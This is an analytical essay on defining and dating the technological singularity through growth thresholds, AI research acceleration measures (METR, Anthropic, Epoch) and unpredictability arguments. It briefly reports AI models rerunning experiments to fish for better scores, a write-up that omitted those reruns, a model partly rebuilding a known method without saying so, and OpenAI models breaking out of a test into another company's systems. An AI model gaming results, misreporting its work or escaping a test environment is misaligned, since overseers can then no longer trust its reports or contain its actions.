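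Kendiukhov nevertheless defines the "strong" singularity as machine intelligence that approaches infinity in finite time. This avoids the need to agree on a threshold, because a quantity that approaches infinity passes every threshold. But whenever someone could check, the quantity would still be finite, so the singularity would not yet have happened. Kendiukhov accepts that infinity is an idealisation that marks a change of regime. Davidson likewise defends models with infinite output as useful only until they break down. A checkable definition must therefore describe the change of regime with a finite number.

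In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He estimated a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and rounded the population up to 10¹⁰, which makes 10²⁶ calculations per second for humanity. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy that much computing, and the world would spend a billion times that amount, a trillion dollars, on computing each year. His curve for computing power is a double exponential, so computing power is still finite in 2045. He expected machines to match the human total in the early 2030s but did not think that would change enough to count as the singularity.

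Unlike IQ, calculations per second have a true zero and a unit, so "a billion times" is a meaningful comparison. But the human baseline is uncertain. Kendiukhov cites estimates of the brain's computing power that run from 3×10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. If computing power doubles every year, going from the lowest estimate to the highest takes about 38 years. Computing power is also not the same as intelligence, as Vinge's example of the dog showed. In his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 but spoke of a millionfold expansion of human intelligence. The billionfold and millionfold figures have different baselines, but the date doesn't seem to depend much on either.

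### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus chose economic output as the quantity and annual growth of 20% as the threshold. The cost of a standard calculation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but cheaper computing alone couldn't raise growth to that level, because people also need goods such as food, and most production also needs labour and materials. The outcome in his model depends on how easily producers can replace labour with "information capital" (computers, software and the like). Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income as it improves, and because capital helps to produce more capital, growth speeds up.

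In one simulation, the number of workers stayed constant, capital improved by 10% a year and the elasticity was 1.25. Growth looked unremarkable for decades, then went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation. The acceleration comes entirely from the shift towards capital. Growth in the model rises without limit but output never becomes infinite, so Nordhaus needed a finite threshold too.

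He then looked for signs of the process in US data, most of it from before 2016.

| Test | Result | Time left on current trends |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | – |
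| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Over 100 years |
| Mismeasured computer inputs show up as fast productivity growth in other industries | Negative | – |

Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year. In the simulation, growth passed 20% when that share reached 80%, which would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years, if the recent trend continued. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near".

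The tests are a good way to make the idea checkable because they use quantities that statisticians already publish. They are weaker as forecasts because Nordhaus extended the two positive trends at their existing pace, whereas the hypothesis is that the pace will change. The simulated economy would itself have failed some of these tests, or barely passed them, for much of its 70 quiet years. A negative result is good evidence that the process was not far advanced by 2016, but it is little help in predicting what a new kind of AI could start later.

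### Thirty per cent, or a doubling in four years

Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. He thought AI could cause it by undoing the effect of the demographic transition, in which richer people stopped having more children. A richer economy could build more AI systems, which would do the work of extra people and produce more ideas. He put the probability of this happening by 2100 at more than 10%. Economists in a survey he cites expected much slower growth. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average, though they weren't asked about AI or explosive growth.

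Extrapolating past growth gives much earlier dates. Davidson reports that Roodman's hyperbolic curve, fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, reaches infinity by 2047, and that a version with random variation gives a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. Davidson does not trust these dates because the model assumes that extra output still produces extra people. Von Foerster's forecast failed because of the same assumption, which would hold again only if AI could replace human workers.

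In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different measure to distinguish a gradual AI takeoff from a sudden one. He called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so Davidson's threshold lies between the two. Christiano's test depends on which doubling comes first, so it can be used to identify the kind of acceleration that took place but not, by itself, to date a singularity.

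AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the same ratio to history. World output has almost always doubled over some period of 4n years before it doubled in n years. Even the industrial revolution followed this pattern, so it counts as slow by this standard. The two apparent exceptions fall between 10,000 BC and 3000 BC, around and after the beginning of farming, when records are very sparse.

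"Slow" is a misleading name, though. On the hyperbolic curve with a = 1 and growth starting at 3%, output doubles in four years between years 25 and 29, then doubles in one year between years 31 and 32. This meets the definition of a slow takeoff, even though output reaches infinity a year later.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

A threshold of 20% or 30% growth is mathematically arbitrary. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is always 1/a divided by the number of years left before output becomes infinite, so the curve has no special point before then. But the choice of threshold matters less than one might expect. This table shows how many years pass before growth over the previous 12 months reaches a given level, if growth starts at 3%.

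| Growth over 12 months | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 years | 46 years |
| 20% (Nordhaus) | 28 years | 56 years |
| 30% (Davidson) | 30 years | 60 years |
| 100% | 32 years | 64 years |
| Infinite | 33 years | 67 years |

Moving from Nordhaus's threshold to Davidson's delays the event by two to four years, while halving *a* delays it by about 30. The threshold also hardly matters if Hanson is right, because growth in an economy that starts to double every few days would pass 20% and 30% at almost the same time. It matters a great deal if growth rises to 25% and stays there, which would count as a singularity under Nordhaus's threshold but not under Davidson's. A 30% threshold is arbitrary, like an age of majority, but people can still use it if they choose it in advance.

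A more serious problem is that output may be the wrong quantity to measure. Statisticians weight goods by their prices, so if AI makes half of all goods nearly free, those goods soon count for very little, and measured growth depends on the other half. Nordhaus found a mild version of this in US consumption from 1929 to 2012, when people spent a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest. AI could therefore transform daily life without measured growth ever reaching 30%.

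### Whether the statistics would show it in time

The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. AI may improve steadily for years while its part is too small to affect the total. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total growth in successive years is then 3%, 4%, 7%, 19%, 58% and 142%. The economy goes from a good year to an unprecedented one in about two years, even though AI's growth rate never changes. Under Christiano's test, this growth counts as sudden because the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete.

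Official figures would be slow to confirm such a change. Governments publish their first estimates of quarterly output weeks after the quarter ends and revise them for years, and they can't report a full year of growth until the year is over. In the example, a government that waited for a year of 30% growth would not find out until AI already produced nearly half of all output, so it would need another indicator to get a warning.

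Small changes in growth are also hard to detect. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, while a broader measure of productivity, adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment, grew by 0.07%. A gap of that size could hide the first signs of an acceleration, but not growth of 30%.

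### The US economy in 2026

By then, the AI boom was large enough to look for in national accounts. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, put US spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the boom with a scenario without it. He estimated that data-centre construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the estimate to about 0.6%.

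The first figure is small mainly because of imports. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on equipment made abroad, which adds nothing to American output. Davidson's and Christiano's thresholds concern world output, which includes chips made in Taiwan. Even so, all the extra spending comes to roughly $440 billion, less than half a percent of annual world output.

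Furman's estimate covers demand, the money people spend because of AI. It leaves out the gains a singularity would require, which come from workers or firms becoming more productive. He thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also find small effects on productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

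The model's estimate may be too low. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses, partly because it was estimated from calm periods. But 0.3% is the total change in the level of output since mid-2024, and Davidson's threshold requires a hundred times as much in a single year. No plausible error in the model closes that gap. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026) reports that Furman expects growth in US output per hour to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

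Information capital probably makes up a larger share of new investment now than when Nordhaus ran his tests, which would make one of his indicators more favourable to a singularity. Business investment in 2026 was at its highest share of GDP since 1982, even though private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres had fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Nordhaus's other positive sign was a rising share of income for capital. In his model, that share would need to reach about 80% before growth passed 20%, and it was about 40% for US business in 2015.

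## AI that improves itself faster and faster

Good expected his ultraintelligent machine to design a better machine than people could, and that machine to design a better one still. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Under this definition, the singularity is that explosion, meaning recursive self-improvement in which each round of gains comes faster than the last.

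Good's argument gives a reason to think that improvement could continue without people, but not that it would speed up. Each machine might take longer than its predecessor to design a better one, or find only a smaller improvement. A savings account with a fixed interest rate also earns interest on its past interest, yet every doubling takes as long as the one before. Whether AI research would accelerate depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

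### From human-level AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in numbered premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level and "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" meant AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
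2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers allowed "before long" to mean centuries and "soon after" to mean decades.

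He gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise requires an "extendible" method, one that people can improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because parents can produce a human-level intelligence but can't get a much cleverer one by doing the same thing better. Copying a brain into software might have the same problem. Machine learning looks much more promising, since companies have repeatedly made better models with more computing power and data and better algorithms.

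The third premise repeats Good's reasoning, and Chalmers saw that it also requires a gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that the first AI+ is 10% better than its predecessor, the next is 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, which is far short of AI++.

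Chalmers also responded to doubts that intelligence is a single quantity. His argument requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as skill at designing AI, and some link between that ability and the others people care about. This makes the claim easier to test, because nobody has to measure intelligence in general. But his conclusion is about reaching a level of intelligence, AI++, which could also happen through decades of steady progress without any explosion.

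### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the assumption that growth will accelerate. He thinks it is an extraordinary claim that its supporters have backed with too little evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the opposite.

One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This steep decline in productivity is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled just over four times while transistor density doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of density. If better chips had been able to do the work of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the decline.

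Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has led to linear growth in Elo ratings. But an extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in the rating means exponential growth in the odds. Neither the rating nor the odds measures how much better a machine has become at research, which is what the feedback depends on.

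Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. The slowest step in a process limits how fast the whole process can go. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has applied this reasoning to coding. If researchers spend half their time on other work that AI can't speed up or replace, even instant, free code can only double their output. Physical limits will also stop any explosion eventually, as Thorstad says, but those limits may be so far above human ability that the explosion would still matter.

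### How much a doubling of research buys

Economists and AI researchers express the disagreement as one number, the returns to research, or *r*, which is how many times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes the software four times as good. "Good" here usually means efficient, so software that is twice as good gets the same results from half the computing power.

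Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time the software doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. That factor is 0.71 with *r* = 2 and 2 with *r* = 0.5. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

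| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17 | 20.2 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 1,023 years |

Research speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Above 1, the model produces hyperbolic growth, which reaches a singularity in finite time. In reality, *r* would fall as software approached its physical limits, so growth would depart from the hyperbolic curve before the singularity. If *r* is only slightly above 1, research speeds up gradually. At 1.2, the fourth doubling still takes more than eight months.

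Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the feedback could well overcome diminishing returns. Epoch AI had estimated *r* at about 1.4 for computer vision, which had the best data, and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

In a follow-up that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted the computer vision figure for several differences between past research and a fully automated lab, and got a median of 1.2. They spread their uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a 58% chance that *r* is above 1. They thought it about 60% likely that full automation would compress three years of AI progress into less than one, and 20% likely that it would compress ten. Their range for *r* includes values at which progress would quickly fizzle out and values at which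 it would rapidly accelerate, so it doesn't settle which would happen.

### Whether scarce computing power would stop the loop

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and software can multiply much faster than chips. Robots and AI might eventually speed up chip production too, but that feedback loop is slower. If labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product, doubling the number of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips raises research effort by only 41%. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before. Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for some of this in their estimate, so applying the full discount to it would count part of the effect twice.

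Under the square-root formula, adding labour can speed up research without limit, even if the number of chips stays fixed. Other formulas cap the speedup. For example, if the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is two-thirds, the value Nordhaus used for labour and capital, and both inputs have equal weight, even infinitely many researchers using the same chips would make research only four times as fast as it is today.

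Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from data on four AI companies, which are too few to settle the matter. Their first method gave about 2.6, which means that labour easily replaces computing power. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the estimate fell to around zero, which means that labour can hardly replace computing power at all. Davidson has responded to such concerns by arguing that AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and run smaller ones, and that more efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments.

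Better evidence arrived in November 2026, after METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary of the result in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

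Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers must be working to produce such a result. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must then be four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

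On Cotra's figures, a shortage of computing power cancels most of the benefit of the extra labour, but what remains is enough to double the pace. The match between ten and 12 is weak support because the ten comes from an assumed formula and the 12 from people's impressions of their own speed. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. Even if research could speed up at most fourfold, progress could still double in pace for a while, and the limit would show only later.

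### AI that does all AI research

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three events: AI doing all AI research, AI contributing most of its own improvement (which Bostrom calls the crossover), and AI progress exceeding some multiple of its earlier pace, regardless of how much of the work AI does. The first and third can happen separately. A company could hand all its research to AI that is cheap but slow, and its progress would not speed up. Another company could double its pace by giving its researchers very good tools, without replacing any of them.

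The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has set unusually precise milestones for automation. In 2025 it defined a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that can do the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Coding tasks don't include choosing which experiments to run. The next milestones are broader. A "superhuman AI researcher" can automate all AI research and make the human researchers obsolete. A "superintelligent AI researcher" must be better than the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one.

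The superhuman coder milestone is nearly well defined, since an auditor with access to the company could count agents and time tasks. The gap in the last milestone is harder to use because research ability has no agreed unit, and hiring can change the gap. If the median researcher scores 100 and the best scores 150, the AI must score 250. If the company then hires someone who scores 180, the AI must score 340, even though the AI hasn't changed.

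All these milestones concern capability, so a company could reach one without dismissing staff or announcing it, and outsiders would need inside access to confirm it. Epoch AI has started a checklist that divides a leading lab's research into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Automating "all AI research" could then mean a 5 on every task. However, the ratings are Epoch's own judgements, and the list may leave tasks out.

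OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, describes AI development inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI described humans as "still central" to AI development.

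A doubling in seven months is fast, but these percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure the share of research that AI does. Agents could reach 100% without doing all AI research if people keep the hardest work for themselves. The percentage could also stay flat while agents do more and more of the work, if people hand over harder tasks as agents improve. Four to eight hours is also short compared with most research projects, which take weeks or months.

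Epoch AI tested a whole project instead. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how it asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, without internet access, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

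Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training, and Sol seemed to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up omitted them.

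Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up. Owen and Bye infer that AI has trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

The experiment is good evidence that AI could not do all AI research in October 2026, because one counterexample is enough to show that. It is weaker evidence of how far the models were behind people, because SDPO worked well enough to publish, and most human projects don't produce a publishable method. A fairer baseline would be the success rate of human teams with the same budget and instructions. The experiment does avoid a common weakness of AI research evaluations. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, points out that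 most of these evaluations cover narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify.

### A doubled pace

Anthropic uses a multiple of past progress as a safety threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, to meet the threshold, AI capabilities must advance as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace. Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity does not count as doubling the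 pace of progress.

This definition is careful and uses a fixed baseline, the fastest past pace. Yet within four months of the policy taking effect, informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

- In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. By METR's calculation, the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not yet".
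- On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's main assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.
- Anthropic's description of its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

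The last two statements are compatible, because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expected doublings makes sense for a safety rule, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going some time ago, and a company that waits for them may take precautions too late. It is a poor way to define an event, because a forecast can satisfy the definition before any doubling has happened, and different forecasters might pick different days.

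The acceleration is also hard to measure. METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. A threshold of two is well inside that range, so we can't tell from this evidence whether Anthropic had reached it. What "twice as fast" means also depends on whether ten points at the top of the index represent as much progress as ten points at the bottom, which is partly the choice of the index's designers.

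Outsiders can see even less. They can plot the scores of released models, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that these scores alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. METR's staff saw much more, but the published assessment omits most of the evidence they found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. Insiders can also miss an acceleration while it is happening. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant one until after it had occurred.

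A tenfold speed-up in progress would be easier to see, because it would be visible in released models within months, whatever the index. Outsiders can also measure one ingredient directly, as METR did in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot covered only one task and compared the two models with each other, not with unaided people, but anyone with access to the models could repeat it each year.

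Other companies use different thresholds. The model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the crossover as the point beyond which a system improves mainly through its own actions rather than through people's work on it. He expected progress to speed up from there, because each improvement would add to the effort going into the next one.

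This definition is hard to apply to METR's figures. Lorica reports a tentative METR estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace has doubled, half of current progress comes from the acceleration, and AI accounts for 80% of that half, or 40% of all progress. Anthropic would then be short of the crossover. But this method counts whatever would disappear without AI as AI's contribution. By the same method, people might contribute nearly 100%, since research would almost stop without them. The two contributions would add up to nearly 140%, so it is unclear what contributing "most" of the progress means.

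Someone could define AI's contribution as the progress that would disappear without it. AI would then account for more than half of progress once it had more than doubled the pace of research by itself, which is nearly the same event as the one in Anthropic's policy. Checking whether this had happened would require knowing how fast research would go without AI. A company could estimate that by taking AI away from randomly chosen teams for a few months, but this would slow those teams down, and outsiders could not run the experiment.

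## A future that humans can no longer predict

Some people define the singularity as the point beyond which humans can no longer predict the future, rather than by how capable AI is or how fast anything grows. The idea comes from Vinge, who thought in 1993 that writers of realistic science fiction were the first to face this problem. They could once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead. Now their extrapolations led to superhuman minds within decades, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even an empire confined to the solar system seemed to belong to beings no human author could portray.

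Ten years earlier, in the magazine *Omni*, Vinge had likened the change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*). Einstein's theory of gravity gives infinite density at that centre, which most physicists take as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. Vinge explained in 1998 that he had wanted a word for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and he thought this implication was probably the name's greatest weakness.

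Other writers moved the comparison from the centre of the black hole to its edge, the event horizon. No light or other signal from inside the horizon can get out, so nobody outside can see in. *Event Horizon Thesis*, a 2012 wiki entry by steven0461, describes the view that people likewise cannot see beyond the singularity. This claim is much stronger than the one Vinge's own explanation supports, which is that people will need new models. Physicists may one day replace the theory that fails at the centre of a black hole, but a better theory would not help anyone outside to see past the horizon.

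### The argument and the chessboard

The stronger claim rests on a short argument:

1. To predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, a person would have to be at least as smart.
2. Once superhuman minds exist, they will shape events.
3. Therefore, humans cannot predict events after superhuman minds arrive.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with Deep Blue. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play the same moves and be just as good at chess.

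That is true of whole games, though not of every move, since a player in check may have only one legal reply. A forecaster can also make up for a lack of skill with time or tools. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone with a copy of the program could work out its next move by hand, but at one position a second, they would need more than 1,100 years to repeat three minutes of its calculations. A beginner with a modern chess engine can often guess a grandmaster's next move in seconds. People's ability to predict superhuman minds may therefore depend on whether they have other machines to help them.

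The second premise is plausible, but superhuman minds would not control everything. The physicist Michael Nielsen listed clearly stated goals that even a dominant AI could not achieve, and Vinge accepted his examples. Vinge thought superhuman minds might prefer places of no use to people, such as the surface of a neutron star, though he worried that second-rate minds might stay behind.

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because the premises are about a mind's actions and the conclusion is about their results. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays chess too poorly to tell the two apart by their moves, and he would make the same guess about either player's next move. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief. When a friend drives him through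 an unfamiliar city, he also cannot predict the turns but knows that they will reach the airport. In both cases he knows what the person wants and that the person is good at getting it.

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% on average, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points raises that to 91%, and a lead of 800 points to 99%. As the gap widens, a weak spectator can predict the result more easily, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to predict.

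Surprising moves alone are not evidence of intelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* points out that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, but is easy to beat. A series of events that baffled every expert could likewise come from a superhuman mind or from disorder.

The chess analogy may make prediction look easier than it is. Everyone knows that Kasparov wants to win, but people may not know a superhuman AI's goals. Kasparov's win is also predictable because his opponent is weaker. A weak spectator cannot predict the winner between two equally strong players, so a world with several rival superhuman minds would be harder to predict than a world with one.

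### What Bostrom thought people could foresee

In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did, according to his introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge noticed that the commenters objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Bostrom's comment, "Singularity and Predictability", distinguished three claims that people had conflated: that technological progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that the future will become unpredictable. He asked whether, if only the first two came true, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had misunderstood. He called this a purely verbal question, but nobody can date the singularity without answering it.

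Bostrom also doubted that the future would become unpredictable. Calling it unpredictable is a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot know the future, not just that they don't know it now. If people believed it, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour.

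Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was to predict the future from values. People will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence its goals, and it will be powerful enough to make the world fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, and the future should settle into whatever state is best according to one of those values. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because events on a track continue to its end.

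This is like predicting where the drive to the airport will end, but on a much larger scale, and it also requires knowing the goal. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. That looks optimistic after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Even knowing the goal might not help much. Bostrom conceded that if a superintelligence had the goal of filling the universe with pleasure, people might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would do that, or imagine how such a life would feel.

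Vinge partly conceded, defending only the claim that superhuman minds would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still intuitively favoured the stronger claim, but he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in outline. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. The milder claim is more plausible, but it is harder to say when it would come true, because new technology has long been getting less understandable to most people.

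### Unpredictable to whom?

Bostrom had pointed out another problem a year earlier in a mailing-list post, *Re: Black Goo* (1997). He was replying to someone who defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom objected that this definition makes the singularity "observer-moment relative", meaning that it depends on who is predicting and when. If he found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even during an explosion of computing power. He suggested calling the concept "the horizon".

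Michael Lorrey, quoted by den Otter in *Re: Singularity* (1998), thought that the singularity would move away as people approached it. They would improve their own intelligence and see further ahead, so it would be "ALWAYS in the future" and nobody would ever reach it. A singularity of this kind resembles the horizon at sea, which moves with the ship, more than the event horizon of a black hole, whose location everyone outside can agree on.

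In *Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"* (1998), Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also doubted that people would remain themselves through such a change, which he compared to an embryo becoming a child. These are good reasons to care about the change, but they don't help us date it.

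Predictability also depends on the question and on how far ahead one looks. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries in advance, weather forecasts are useful for a week or so, and hardly anyone can predict next month's share prices. Over long enough periods, the future has always been unpredictable. Nobody in 1800 could have foreseen antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the internet, but no date in the next two centuries stands out as the moment when prediction failed.

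A defender of Vinge could reply that a person from 1800 could have learned how a telephone works, whereas a goldfish never could. That is fair, but it concerns understanding rather than prediction, so it needs a different test.

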